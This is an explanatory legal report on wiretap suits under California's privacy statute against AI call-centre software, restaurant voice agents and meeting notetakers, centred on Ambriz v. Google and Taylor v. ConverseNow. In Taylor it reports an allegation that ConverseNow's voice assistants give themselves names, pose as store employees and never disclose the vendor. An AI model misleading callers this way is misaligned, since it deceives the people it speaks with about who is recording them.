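# Wiretap lawsuits against AI voice agents, meeting notetakers and assistants

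## How AI tools capture conversations and what wiretap law forbids

People in the United States are suing companies whose AI tools answer phone calls, transcribe meetings or read messages, claiming that the tools capture conversations without the consent of everyone involved. Most of the suits rely on the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), a 1967 law against wiretapping and secret recording that allows damages of $5,000 per violation. In October 2026, two privacy lawyers reported in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) that plaintiffs were still bringing such claims, and that their lawyers were changing how they wrote complaints because some early defences had succeeded. Bleicher and Landis cited suits against SoundHound AI, whose software answers restaurant phones; Granola, which makes a meeting notetaker; and Google, over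 the Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet.

Bleicher and Landis work for ZwillGen, a law firm that advises companies. They gave no count of AI suits, and the word "multiply" in their title is based on three cases. The nearest available count covers suits over tracking software on websites. The Alliance for Legal Fairness, an advocate for defendants that sponsored a 2026 bill to narrow CIPA, told legislators that these suits had increased from about 600 in early 2025 to 4,000 eighteen months later. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeated those numbers in its analysis *SB 690* (2026).

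Almost every ruling in the AI cases so far has been on a motion to dismiss, a request to end a case early. Judges decide these motions by assuming the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so most descriptions of how the products handle audio come from plaintiffs, who often quote the companies' own websites and privacy policies. Many of the suits are proposed class actions, in which one or a few people sue on behalf of a larger group that a court has not yet approved as a class.

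### Where the audio goes

Four kinds of product account for most of the dispute over live speech. Each captures speech differently, and liability depends a good deal on who received the words and when.

A call-centre assistant is software from an outside company (the vendor) that processes a conversation between a customer and a human employee while they talk, such as when a customer phones a bank. *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc* (2025), a ruling about restaurant calls by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes an earlier case in which a Capital One customer sued over Amazon Connect, a service that records and analyses callers' voices and provides the data to the bank. Amazon's service terms, which the customer quoted, let Amazon use the content to develop and improve its own machine-learning products. Other vendors of call-centre assistants have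 faced suits over software that builds a voiceprint, a set of measurements of a voice that can identify the speaker, or that works out why a person called and how the call ended.

A voice agent can take a call with nobody from the business on the line. Eliza Taylor, who ordered a pizza from a Domino's in Delano, California, alleges that the vendor, ConverseNow, redirected her call to its own servers and recorded it. She says a virtual assistant introduces itself within seconds, takes the order, confirms the address and collects the card details. ConverseNow then sends the order to the restaurant. The company says on its website that live agents may listen in to finish complicated orders and help the system learn from them, and that its "self-learning system" improves by using millions of conversations a month. The woman suing SoundHound makes similar claims about her call to a Chipotle. She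 alleges that SoundHound transcribed the call in real time, kept what she said to improve its models, and shared some call data with outside contractors. In both accounts, the vendor receives the caller's words before the restaurant receives anything.

An AI notetaker transcribes and summarises a meeting. The familiar kind either joins a video call as an extra participant, visible in the attendee list, or connects through an application programming interface, which lets one program get data from another. The law firm MoFo explains in *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers* that the host enables the tool and that it starts working once people have joined, often using a cloud service that converts speech to text in real time. Attendees may see a notice that the meeting is being transcribed, but its form and timing vary by platform, and on some systems only the host or the subscriber can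 change the settings.

What happens to the recording afterwards is harder to establish. Professionals worry most about not knowing where the data is stored and for how long, according to *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. According to the same story, many notetakers create a voiceprint for each speaker, and some companies resell the data or train models on confidential transcripts. The plaintiffs suing Otter, whose notetaker joins meetings as a visible bot, allege that the company both stores conversation data and uses it for training.

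Granola's notetaker works without sending a bot to the meeting. It allegedly captures both sides of the conversation from the microphone and speakers on the user's own computer and produces a live transcript. The plaintiff says that Granola advertises the absence of a bot as a selling point. Granola offers a chat message and a video watermark to notify other participants, but the customer has to switch them on. On certain subscription plans, the company allegedly uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out. Bleicher and Landis point out that participants without a Granola account cannot opt out.

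In all four, the conversation may be reused for training, but the defences differ more. A vendor whose software took a customer's order can say that the customer was talking to it, which is hard to say when the software overhears a bank employee. A visible bot gives its maker some basis for arguing that people who saw it and kept talking had agreed. Granola's maker has a much weaker basis for that argument, but a meeting participant did start the recording on their own machine.

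### What the California statute forbids

CIPA replaced laws that had let one person on a phone call record it without telling the other. Legislators wrote in its preamble that new eavesdropping devices and techniques had become a serious threat to personal liberty. They made violations both crimes and grounds for a lawsuit. The AI suits rely mainly on three of its sections.

Section 631 of the California Penal Code is the wiretapping provision. It is one very long sentence, which courts divide into four clauses. A person breaks the law by:

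1. intentionally tapping, or making an unauthorised connection with, a telegraph or telephone wire, line, cable or instrument;
2. willfully, and without the consent of all parties, reading or trying to learn the contents of a message while it is in transit, or while someone is sending it from or receiving it at a place in California;
3. using, or trying to use or pass on, information from either of those acts;
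4. aiding, employing, agreeing with or conspiring with someone else to do any of these things.

The first clause names telephone and telegraph equipment. The second covers "any message, report, or communication" and applies most directly to software that transcribes conversations as people speak. The third could cover training, because a vendor that improves its models with what callers said has arguably used the information, but a plaintiff must first prove a breach of the first or second clause. The fourth can apply to the business that hired the vendor, such as a restaurant, clinic or employer. Accident is a defence because the first clause requires intention and the second willfulness. Federal judges have read the intent requirement to mean a deliberate act. Telephone companies and public utilities are exempt, but only for what they do to build, maintain or run their own services.

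Section 632 forbids anyone to intentionally use an electronic amplifying or recording device to eavesdrop on or record a "confidential communication" without the consent of all parties. It covers conversations in person as well as by phone.

In *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that a conversation is confidential if a party reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it, whether or not that party minds the contents getting out later. Some California courts had previously read "confidential" to mean secret. The case arose from a family dispute over an estate, in which a woman had taped her husband's calls with his son, including some that were only about directions or the time of a meeting. Under the court's test, a person who calls to order a pizza does not need to show that the order was secret, but does need to have reasonably expected that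 no one was recording. An announcement at the start of the call that it is being recorded can remove that expectation.

The California Penal Code's *Section 632.7* (2023) forbids anyone to intercept or receive a call involving a cellular or cordless phone and intentionally record it without the consent of all parties, even if the call is not confidential. In *Flanagan*, the justices explained that legislators protected all such calls because radio signals are easy to pick up and no practical step could guarantee privacy. The section's list of covered telephone combinations includes neither two landlines nor two computers in a video meeting. Consistent with that list, the SoundHound plaintiff, who was on the phone, invokes sections 631, 632 and 632.7, while the Granola plaintiff relies on 631 and 632 alone.

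### The party exemption

Section 631 requires the consent of all parties to a communication but does not expressly exempt the parties themselves. Courts created the rule that a participant cannot be liable under it for eavesdropping. Two California cases about ordinary telephones still shape nearly every argument over AI vendors.

In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), the California Court of Appeal rejected a section 631 claim against a man who had secretly recorded his own phone call. Robert Ulrich, public information officer for the city of San Jose, had phoned Harold Rogers, a city council candidate, to tell him that Rogers's organisation could not use the council chambers for free. When Rogers grew angry and, according to Ulrich, threatening, Ulrich began taping the call without telling him. He later played part of the tape to the vice mayor.

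The judges gave two reasons. They thought that a participant who records a conversation does not intercept a message in transit, but transcribes it as it arrives. They also read the whole section in light of its purpose, which was to stop eavesdropping, and reasoned that "only a third party can listen secretly to a private conversation" because each participant knows that the other is listening.

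Ten years later, in *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), the California Supreme Court considered a case in which a third person had listened to a call. A recently divorced woman phoned her former husband from Joan Clark's place of business and asked Clark to listen on an extension. Clark did, and later testified at an arbitration hearing about what she had heard. The former husband sued Clark, who argued that a message is no longer in transit once it reaches the phone at the other end, and that section 631 in any case forbids only wiretaps. The court rejected both arguments because the second clause also covers messages that someone is sending or receiving in California, and does not require special equipment.

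The justices' broader reasoning has been more influential than their holding. Anyone who confides in another person risks having the listener repeat it. The justices considered this substantially different from letting an "unannounced second auditor", whether a person or a machine, hear the words as the speaker says them. They also imagined someone getting around the ban on taping by asking a secretary to transcribe a call secretly over an extension, and thought the legislature had probably meant section 631 to prohibit this. AI notetakers do roughly the same transcription with software.

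*Ribas* left the result in *Rogers* in place and called it correct in a footnote. But *Ribas* weakened the first of the two reasons in *Rogers*. If the second clause covers messages on arrival, a participant's recorder is not exempt merely because it works at the receiving end. The exemption now depends on the second reason, that a participant is not a secret listener.

Section 631 does not apply to an AI vendor whose software is like Ulrich's tape recorder, a device in the hands of someone entitled to be in the conversation, but it does apply to a vendor that is like Clark listening on the extension. Federal judges in California have split over how to tell the two apart. Some use an extension test, under which a vendor is only its client's tool unless it uses the data for itself. Others use a capability test, under which being able to use the data is enough to make the vendor more than a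 tool. The facts of the old cases do not decide between these tests, because Ulrich's recorder had no manufacturer keeping a copy and Clark, as far as the opinion shows, had no use of her own for what she heard.

### Why a participant who records can still be liable

A defendant who wins on the party exemption can still face a claim under section 632, which has no such exemption. In *Warden v. Kahn* (1979), a lawyer, Lew Warden, sued his former client Melvin Kahn for taping their phone calls. The California Court of Appeal threw out the section 631 claim, citing *Rogers*, but let the section 632 claim proceed.

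The judges relied first on the wording of Section 632, which applies to a person who "eavesdrops upon or records" a confidential communication without the consent of all parties. A participant can record a conversation. An earlier version of the law had covered only someone "not a party to the communication" who acted without the consent of any party, but the legislature deleted that phrase and changed "any" to "all". Another section of CIPA lets a participant record to gather evidence of certain crimes, which would be unnecessary if participants were already free to record. The judges also thought the harm was much the same whether a participant or an outsider made the recording, because a speaker who doesn't know about the recorder loses control over who hears the words first-hand.

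One of the three judges dissented, writing that CIPA's preamble refers to eavesdropping and that a person who tapes his own call is not eavesdropping. He had a point about consistency, because the majority in *Rogers* had used the same preamble to keep participants out of section 631. But the reading he rejected has held, and the California Supreme Court extended the principle to mobile phones in *Smith v. LoanMe, Inc*, holding that section 632.7 applies to parties as well as nonparties. The appeal court in that case had ruled the other way, against what the privacy group EPIC, in *California Supreme Court Rules Phone Calls Cannot be Recorded Without Consent* (2021), described as decades of cases and guidance treating California as a "two party consent" state.

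An AI vendor using the tape-recorder defence escapes section 631 if it persuades a judge that it is merely a recording device for the restaurant. But section 632 forbids that recording if the call was confidential and the caller did not agree to be recorded. The restaurant may then be the one exposed to liability, and a plaintiff has to sue whoever actually committed the violation. In *Warden*, the judges dismissed the claims against the people to whom Kahn had allegedly passed his tapes because nobody alleged that they had recorded anything.

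### One party's consent or everyone's

Plaintiffs' lawyers favour California law mainly because it requires the consent of all parties. The federal statute, known as the Wiretap Act or the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA), normally requires much less. In the simplified terms of the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* (2012), it covers telephone, face-to-face and computer communications, and it makes intercepting them a crime and a ground for civil damages. But under the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), a private person may intercept a conversation if that person is a party to it or if one party has consented beforehand, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong).

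The federal and California consent rules differ greatly in their effect on these products, because somebody in the conversation has nearly always chosen to use the tool. The bank installed the call-centre software, or a meeting host enabled the notetaker. The Otter plaintiffs themselves say that only the account holder consented. That one person's consent is normally enough under the federal statute, but CIPA also requires consent from the caller or everyone else in the meeting. California can set a stricter rule than Congress, and the judges in *Warden* noted that the state's high court had already said so.

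### What a violation costs

Section 637.2 lets a person injured by a violation of these prohibitions sue. Under the current text, which GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 690* (2026), the plaintiff can recover $5,000 per violation or three times actual damages, whichever is greater, and ask a court to order the conduct to stop. SB 690, a bill that the governor signed in September 2026, left those amounts unchanged. The plaintiff need not have suffered actual damages. In *Ribas*, when the fixed sum was $3,000, the justices let the former husband pursue it even though the only actual loss he claimed came from Clark's testimony, for which the law gave her immunity.

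For most callers, the fixed sum of $5,000 will be larger than tripled damages, which exceed it only when a person has lost more than about $1,667. Few people could trace a loss of that size to a recorded pizza order. If a voice agent records 10,000 callers and a court finds one violation for each, the damages come to $50 million, even if no caller has shown a financial loss.

To recover that total, the plaintiffs would need a court to approve the class and would have to prove that the violation extended to all 10,000. Under section 632, that could mean determining what different callers heard at the start of the call and whether they reasonably expected not to be recorded.

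The total could also be higher if damages are counted per call, since people call more than once. In *Flanagan*, the jury awarded the son $5,000 for each of 24 calls, or $120,000. The trial judge cut this to a single award of $5,000. An appeal court rejected the limit of one award per victim, but it allowed only $10,000, for two calls, because it used the narrower definition of "confidential" that the state's highest court then overturned. At $5,000 per call, the same 10,000 people phoning twice each would bring the total to $100 million.

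Sums like these put pressure on defendants well before trial. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that businesses facing CIPA claims over website tracking generally settle quickly because the potential liability is so large. ConverseNow says it handles millions of calls a month for more than a thousand stores in 43 states. Only some of those calls can have involved California, but 10,000 would be a very small share of the total.

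## Call-centre assistants: Ambriz v. Google

In October 2023, Misael Ambriz sued Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California over software that he says listened in when he phoned Verizon for customer service. Other callers later joined the suit, which is a proposed class action. In February 2025, the judge refused to dismiss the case. She held that Google could count as an outsider to the calls, and so be liable under section 631, if it was able to use the conversations for its own purposes. The plaintiffs did not have to allege that it had used them.

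### Google's software and the first dismissal

Google sells its Cloud Contact Center AI to businesses that run customer service lines. In *Ambriz v. Google, LLC* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California drew on Ambriz's complaint to describe what the software does. It can answer the phone as a "virtual agent" and talk with the caller. It can also stay on the line after a human employee takes over, transcribing the call in real time, working out what the caller wants, and showing the employee articles, step-by-step guidance and suggested replies. It also gives managers an analysis of callers' moods and reasons for phoning.

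Ambriz says he spoke to the virtual agent first and then to a Verizon employee. He alleges that Google's software transcribed and analysed the entire second conversation, and that he did not expect a company other than Verizon to be listening.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed Ambriz's first complaint in June 2024 because section 631 exempts phone companies and their agents when they act to operate the company's services. Ambriz's lawyer conceded at the hearing that Verizon is a phone company. Judge Lin found that Ambriz's own allegations made Google its agent, because Verizon had hired Google to deal with its customers and callers would reasonably believe the virtual agent was Verizon's. She treated customer service as part of operating the company. Ambriz argued that the exemption covers only wiretapping that is necessary to phone service, but she found no such limit in the text. She doubted that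 he could fix the complaint but allowed him to amend it.

The plaintiffs avoided the exemption by adding people who had called businesses other than phone companies. By the 2025 ruling, the case concerned software that Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot used in their call centres, according to MediaPost's *Google Must Face Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant*. A vendor working for Home Depot cannot claim to be a phone company's agent. Nearshore Americas reported that Home Depot was itself a defendant, alongside Google, in a nearly identical suit filed four months after Ambriz's.

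### Two tests for an outside vendor

Google then had to rely on the argument that its software was only a tool of the businesses that used it. When the suit still concerned Verizon alone, Google had described the product as "the modern equivalent of a tape recorder", as MediaPost reported in *Google Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant*. The argument builds on the party exemption. Home Depot can record its own calls without breaching section 631, just as Robert Ulrich could in *Rogers*, and using a recorder made by another company did not turn Ulrich's recording into eavesdropping.

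Federal judges had already disagreed about this argument in cases over session replay, software that records what visitors do on a website for the site's owner to play back. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), software from a company called FullStory captured visitors' keystrokes, mouse clicks and scrolling on Noom's website. The judge held that FullStory was an extension of Noom because it captured clients' data, kept it on its own servers and let them analyse it, and nobody had alleged that FullStory used the data itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed both lines of cases in *Taylor v. ConverseNow* and called *Graham* the paradigm of the extension test.

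The best argument for that test is that hiring a vendor may not give anyone new access to what a customer said. A business is entitled to hear its own customers, so section 631 would not apply if it wrote its own recording software and ran it on its own computers. Renting the same software from a company that only stores the recordings leaves the customer in much the same position. A stricter rule would mainly burden businesses too small to build such tools.

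In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge in the same district rejected this approach in a case about similar software. He held that the software provider, ActiveProspect, was a third party because it was capable of using the recordings for its own benefit. His main argument was about the structure of section 631. If a vendor breached the second clause, on reading messages in transit, only when it used the conversation for itself, every such vendor would also breach the third clause, on using the information, and the third clause would be redundant. Judges generally avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant.

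The capability test preserves the distinction between the clauses. A vendor that could use the calls for itself but does not may still breach the first or second clause, and if it does use them, it also breaches the third. The *Taylor* judge explained this distinction in a footnote.

The redundancy argument is weaker than it first looks, because section 631 covers people as well as software. Joan Clark, who listened on the extension in *Ribas*, would breach the second clause even if she never used what she heard. The extension test considers use only to decide whether a vendor is separate from its client, so the third clause would not be redundant under that test, although it would overlap with the second for software vendors.

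*Javier* also relied on *Ribas*, where the California Supreme Court was concerned that an unannounced second auditor was hearing the conversation and did not ask what Clark intended to do with it. This is a good reason not to make liability depend on a vendor's actual use, but it is also a reason to doubt the capability test, because the court did not ask what Clark was *able* to do with the conversation either. Taken at face value, the reasoning in *Ribas* would make any separate company that receives the words a third party. Some judges have taken roughly that position by asking only whether the provider is a separate legal entity, including in *Saleh v. Nike* (2021). The *Taylor* judge found that approach less helpful.

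Section 631 does not mention capability, so the test is best understood as a compromise. It treats a vendor as a listener if the vendor could use the conversations for its own purposes, but not if it supplies only a recorder. Federal judges applying a California statute have to predict how the California Supreme Court would read it, and one district judge's prediction does not bind another.

### The February 2025 ruling

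Judge Lin chose the capability test. According to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025), she reasoned that one clause of section 631 already includes a use requirement and that judges should not read it into the others. The law firm Goodwin (2025) called the reasoning she took from *Javier* expansive.

Judge Lin then had to decide whether the plaintiffs had alleged enough to show that Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes. Google's terms of service allow it to do so if the client business gives permission, and she found that this supported a "plausible inference" that Google had the technology. MediaPost quoted her as saying it would be "illogical" for Google to give itself a conditional right to do something it could not do.

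The choice of test mattered more here than in most of the later cases. Google pointed out in its motion that the plaintiffs did not allege that it used the call data for its own purposes, and the plaintiffs answered that Google was capable of doing so. Google would probably have won on this point under the extension test.

Judge Lin rejected three other defences to the section 631 claim. Google argued that section 631 applies to a "person" and that the plaintiffs had described the conduct of software. She answered that a corporation is legally a person and that Google had acted through its technology. Her answer matters for AI tools generally because, with many of them, no vendor employee hears the call. Google had made a similar point in March 2024, when it called the product a "fancy tape recorder" that involved no human eavesdropping, according to Law360's *Ambriz v. Google, LLC*. The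 argument was already hard to make after *Ribas*, which described the second auditor as either a person or a mechanical device.

Google also argued that the plaintiffs had not shown that it intercepted anything in transit. Judge Lin found their allegations sufficient because the plaintiffs said the software transcribed calls, identified what callers wanted and suggested guidance to employees while the calls were going on.

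The last of these defences concerned the telephone equipment listed in the first clause of section 631. Google said it was unclear how the plaintiffs had made their calls. Judge Lin replied that every smartphone has a telephone component and that eavesdropping on a call necessarily involves it. She thought limiting the clause to landlines would defeat the legislature's purpose of protecting privacy and depart from how California courts apply old statutes to new technology.

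Ambriz had a separate claim about his own calls to Verizon under section 637.5 of CIPA. That section forbids anyone who receives subscriber information from a satellite or cable television corporation to record or listen to conversations inside a subscriber's home without consent. Google argued that his phone provider was not such a corporation, but Judge Lin followed other courts that had held it was. She thought it plausible that Google had received subscriber information, since customers usually have to identify their account when they call for help. Ambriz also alleged that he had phoned from home. The claim therefore went forward, which let him sue over his Verizon calls without relying on section 631, whose phone-company exemption had ended his first complaint.

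### When the contract forbids training

Many businesses would want a vendor to promise not to train its models on their customers' calls. If the vendor keeps that promise, it remains the client's tool under the extension test, and a section 631 claim against it should fail unless the plaintiff can allege that it broke the promise or used the calls in some other way. Under the capability test, the vendor may still be a third party. According to the National Law Review's *Extension Vs. Capability* (2025), Google argued that its contracts prohibited it from using the data, but Judge Lin held that the prohibition did not remove its ability to do so.

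This result is harsh for the careful vendor, which faces the same wiretapping claim, at the same $5,000 per violation, as a competitor that trains on every call. The competitor's training could add a claim under the third clause, but that may make little practical difference to a caller who can recover the fixed sum anyway.

A reasonable counterargument is that contractual protection is a weak substitute for everyone's consent. The contract is between the vendor and the client business, and the caller usually has no say in it. Under Google's terms, a business could, without asking its customers, waive that protection by giving Google permission to use their calls.

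Contractual limits can still matter after *Ambriz*. Judge Lin inferred capability from a right that Google had reserved. If a vendor bars itself from using the data even with permission, a judge has less to infer from. The plaintiff would then need other facts, some of which will be easy to find. William Farley and Caitlin Saladrigas of Holland & Knight warn in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (2026) that plaintiffs' lawyers search vendors' websites and marketing for statements about model training. The National Law Review article reports that the terms of some major AI notetakers allowed training on users' data.

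Judges also disagree about how much a plaintiff must allege. In *Yockey v. Salesforce*, a chat software case, the judge adopted the capability test in 2023 but dismissed the complaint because it did not show that Salesforce could do anything with the chats except pass them to its client, Kaiser. The plaintiffs then alleged in more detail how Salesforce used conversations to train AI models and improve its products, and the judge allowed the claim in 2024. In *Williams v. What If Holdings* (2022), another judge found no liability where the provider allegedly only stored the data.

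The version of the test that is strictest for vendors came from *Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services* (2024), the suit over Capital One's use of Amazon Connect. The judge noted that there was "no evidence" that the service was "incapable of using the data for any other purpose". When a vendor moves to dismiss, plaintiffs hardly ever have evidence of what its systems cannot do, and the vendor has not yet had to produce any. If a lack of such evidence is enough to fail the test, nearly every hosted call-analysis tool will fail it at that stage.

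The strongest answer would be a system that the vendor cannot use for itself, such as one that runs on the client's own computers and sends nothing back. Encrypting stored recordings with a key that only the client holds would help prevent the vendor from using them later, but it would not fully solve the problem for a service that transcribes speech on the vendor's servers, because the software has to process the words in readable form at some point.

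Some accounts of *Ambriz* make the test sound even broader. *Google May Be Unlawfully Eavesdropping with AI, According to Federal Court* (Ravia and Hammer, 2025) describes the ruling as being about Google's technical capability to *access* call content. Any vendor that transcribes calls on its own servers has that access, so if access were enough, the capability test would be hard to distinguish from the separate-entity approach in *Saleh*. Judge Lin asked the narrower question of whether Google could use the data for its own benefit, although *Gladstone* suggests that the difference may be small in practice.

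### Other call-analysis tools

*Ambriz* was one of several decisions that extended the capability test from website software to live phone calls. In *Turner v. Nuance Communications* (2024), voice recognition software built a voiceprint of each caller. The judge held that Nuance could be a third party because it might use the voiceprints to improve its own product, and did not need to find that it had done so. The judge also noted that a "growing number" of district courts had agreed with the capability approach.

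In *Gladstone*, a federal judge in Washington state took the same view of Amazon Connect, finding that the service had "capabilities beyond that of a mere tape recorder". Amazon's terms allowed it to use calls for its own machine learning, so the inference that it could use them for its own purposes was at least as strong as in *Ambriz*.

The software in *Tate v. VITAS Healthcare* (2025) monitored calls and produced data about why people had phoned and how the calls had ended. A judge in California's Eastern District held that the vendor was able to use this data to improve its product. Judges have accepted different outputs as signs of capability, from a biometric measurement to a label recording that a call ended in an appointment. These tools all extract information from the conversation, and a vendor can often reuse that information in ways it could not reuse a plain recording.

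In November 2025, a Southern District judge considered the test in *Valencia v. Invoca*. Invoca's software allegedly recorded people who phoned its client for support and ran the conversations through an AI system, which gave the client dashboards, reports and searchable transcripts. According to Farley and Saladrigas, the plaintiff said it spotted particular phrases and detected callers' sentiment without telling them. Invoca argued that it was merely an extension of its client. The judge acknowledged the split, adopted what Farley and Saladrigas call the "mere capability" approach, and refused to dismiss the CIPA claim.

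*Valencia* is weaker support for the capability test than its wording suggests. The judge found that the plaintiff had alleged both that Invoca could use the data for itself and that it did. Those allegations would probably have met the extension test too. The same is true of *Taylor*, an August 2025 decision about restaurant calls that adopted the capability test. Defence lawyers can fairly say that some judges who endorsed the capability test didn't need it to decide their cases.

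Some rulings have also favoured defendants. In *Taylor*, ConverseNow cited four cases about online chat in which judges had found no allegation that the software provider used the chats for anything but its clients' benefit. One of them, *Jones v. Tonal Systems* (2024), came from the Southern District, which later decided *Valencia*. In *Cody v. Ring* (2024), the plaintiff did allege that a chat provider harvested transcripts, but the judge found the claim too vague even under the capability approach.

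The trend in call-analysis cases nonetheless favours plaintiffs, partly because of the products themselves. Vendors sell call-analysis software on what it learns from calls, and often advertise that it improves with use, whereas a chat box can be useful to a business without learning anything from the messages it carries. Farley and Saladrigas wrote in May 2026 that courts had still set no bright-line rules and were ruling both ways.

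### Whether the vendor read anything

A vendor that counts as a third party breaches the second clause only if it also read the message in transit or tried to. Being able to read the message while carrying it is not enough.

The strongest appellate ruling for defendants depended on this point. In *Gutierrez v. Converse*, decided in July 2025, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit considered a chat feature that Converse, the shoe company, ran on its website using Salesforce software. Nora Gutierrez, who had used the feature, sued Converse rather than Salesforce, under the clause of section 631 that covers helping someone else wiretap. Business groups filed their own brief in the appeal, the *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025).

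Converse had won at summary judgment, the stage at which a judge looks at the evidence and ends the case if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. The appeal judges agreed, finding no evidence that Salesforce had read Gutierrez's messages, or tried to learn what they said, while they were in transit. Converse therefore could not be liable for helping Salesforce commit a violation.

*Gutierrez* left the dispute between the extension and capability tests unresolved, but it does show that capability is not a substitute for reading. Even if a company could mine every message on its servers next year, that would not show that it read a particular message as a customer sent it. Both *Yockey* and *Gutierrez* involved Salesforce's chat software. The allegations about training in *Yockey* were enough to make Salesforce a third party at the start of a case, but the claim in *Gutierrez* failed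 once the plaintiff had to produce evidence of reading.

The ruling is an unpublished memorandum, so it does not bind judges in later cases. It also came at a later stage than *Ambriz*, when the judges could consider evidence about Salesforce's software, not just allegations.

The difference between the products may matter more. Chat software can deliver a customer's message to an employee without analysing it, but Google's call-centre software has to process a caller's question during the call to suggest a reply in time to be useful. If the plaintiffs can prove that the software works as they describe, Google will have trouble arguing that there was no attempt to learn the contents of the conversation. It could still argue that software does not "read" or "learn" within the meaning of a 1967 statute when no person at the company sees the result, but Judge Lin's view that Google acts through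 its technology makes that argument harder.

Timing could help other vendors more. A tool that gives managers a weekly dashboard may record calls live and analyse them only afterwards. The vendor may then do nothing but record during the call, and its lawyers could argue that it read nothing until the message had arrived. *Ribas* limits this argument because the second clause also covers a message while someone is receiving it in California, but *Ribas* does not extend to analysis done hours later. For a product like Invoca's, the outcome could depend on when each step of the analysis runs.

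Plaintiffs do not need that evidence when they file a complaint. In November 2026, a California federal judge allowed a wiretapping claim against a laser hair removal chain that had allegedly shared customers' health information with Google. The judge found it plausible that someone had read a customer's communications in transit, according to Law360's *Laser Hair Removal Co. Can't Shave Google Tracking Suit*. *Gutierrez* has therefore not stopped such claims at the pleading stage, but it gives defendants a good reason to keep contesting them after losing a motion to dismiss.

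### Judge Bybee's concurrence

Plaintiffs can avoid the reading requirement by relying on the first clause of section 631, which covers tapping and has no such requirement. The *Ambriz* plaintiffs rely on both the first and second clauses.

In *Gutierrez*, Judge Jay Bybee wrote separately to say that the first clause does not apply to the internet. He thought any extension to newer technology should come from California's legislature or appellate courts, not from federal judges. The second clause's broader wording supports his reading, since the legislature could have used similar language in the first.

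His approach conflicts with Judge Lin's willingness to read an old statute in light of new technology, though the legislature's stated concern about new devices and techniques partly supports her. The disagreement probably matters little for Google's call-centre software, because Ambriz and the other plaintiffs say they made phone calls, which is close to what the first clause plainly describes. The concurrence is a greater threat to claims about website chat and video meetings, which may not involve a telephone line. Calls that travel partly over the internet are harder to classify, and a strict reading of the clause could leave plaintiffs arguing about network equipment. The concurrence is not binding, since it is one judge's opinion attached to an unpublished ruling, but it gives defendants an appellate judge's argument to cite.

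### Google's argument that callers knew

The *Ambriz* plaintiffs have since filed a third amended complaint about calls to Home Depot, Uber, Discover and Verizon. Google moved to dismiss it in June 2026, arguing mainly that callers had consented. It said these businesses had told callers that they used outside service providers to record and assist with calls. According to MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026), Google described the notices as "unambiguous disclosures" that it "strictly requires all its customers to provide".

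If a judge accepts this defence, the capability test will matter little to the outcome, because a third party that everyone has agreed to does not violate the second clause. The defence also fits the reasoning in *Ribas*, where the court objected to an *unannounced* auditor.

In August, the plaintiffs replied that Google needed consent for its own interception and could not get it from the policies of the companies whose employees were on the line, according to MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026). The dispute is partly about what a caller agrees to by staying on the line. A customer who hears that a call may be recorded probably expects Home Depot to keep a copy, but may not expect another company's software to follow the conversation and prompt the employee. Farley and Saladrigas think a standard recording notice may not be enough where a plaintiff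 alleges undisclosed live analysis by a third party. Google's argument is stronger if its clients' notices mention service providers that assist with calls, but weaker if callers had to find that wording in an online privacy policy.

Google requires its clients to give notice, but they may not have done so on every call. The wording of the notice could also differ between Uber and Discover, or change from year to year. Such differences would make it harder to treat all the callers as one class, so the consent defence could help Google even if it does not end the case now.

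Google filed its reply in support of dismissal on September 10, 2026, and said that the plaintiffs had made "striking concessions", according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026). Nearly three years after Ambriz sued, the two sides were still arguing over whether the complaint could proceed.

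## Voice agents that take restaurant orders: ConverseNow and SoundHound

Google's call-centre software allegedly listened in while customers talked to another company's employees. A voice agent that takes restaurant orders talks to the customer itself, so its vendor can also argue that it was a party to the call. In August 2025, Judge Susan Illston rejected that defence in *Taylor v. ConverseNow* and let Eliza Taylor's proposed class action go forward. ConverseNow has since agreed to settle. In a newer suit, *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, the caller heard a notice that her call would be recorded but says it left out important information.

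### Taylor's call to Domino's

According to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Taylor phoned the restaurant and an automated voice allegedly thanked her for calling Domino's and asked how it could help. She gave her name, address and credit card details, believing Domino's was the only other party on the line. She alleges in her complaint that ConverseNow's assistants give callers a "name" and present themselves as store employees, and that nobody tells callers about ConverseNow.

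She also cited ConverseNow's terms for restaurants, which forbid them from suggesting that ConverseNow provides, sponsors or endorses their customer data. This is weak evidence of concealment, because a restaurant could obey that term and still tell callers that another company's software was answering the phone.

Taylor sued in January 2025 under sections 631 and 632, and ConverseNow moved to dismiss, arguing first that it was only an extension of Domino's. Judge Illston applied the capability test and treated ConverseNow as a third party. Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) notes that the judge drew on ConverseNow's website and privacy policy, as quoted in the complaint.

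According to ConverseNow's website, what its system learns from calls improves the experience "for new and existing partners alike". If so, Taylor's order may have helped ConverseNow serve Domino's competitors, which makes it hard to describe the company as merely a tool of Domino's. According to its privacy policy, ConverseNow also uses information to improve its advertisements, which does little to benefit Domino's.

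### When the vendor answers the phone

The second clause of section 631 concerns messages in transit. ConverseNow argued that, under this clause, Taylor had to explain how its software worked or how the interception took place. Judge Illston found Taylor's account sufficient, borrowing a definition from the federal Wiretap Act, under which the Ninth Circuit treats interception of a phone call as "acquisition contemporaneous with transmission".

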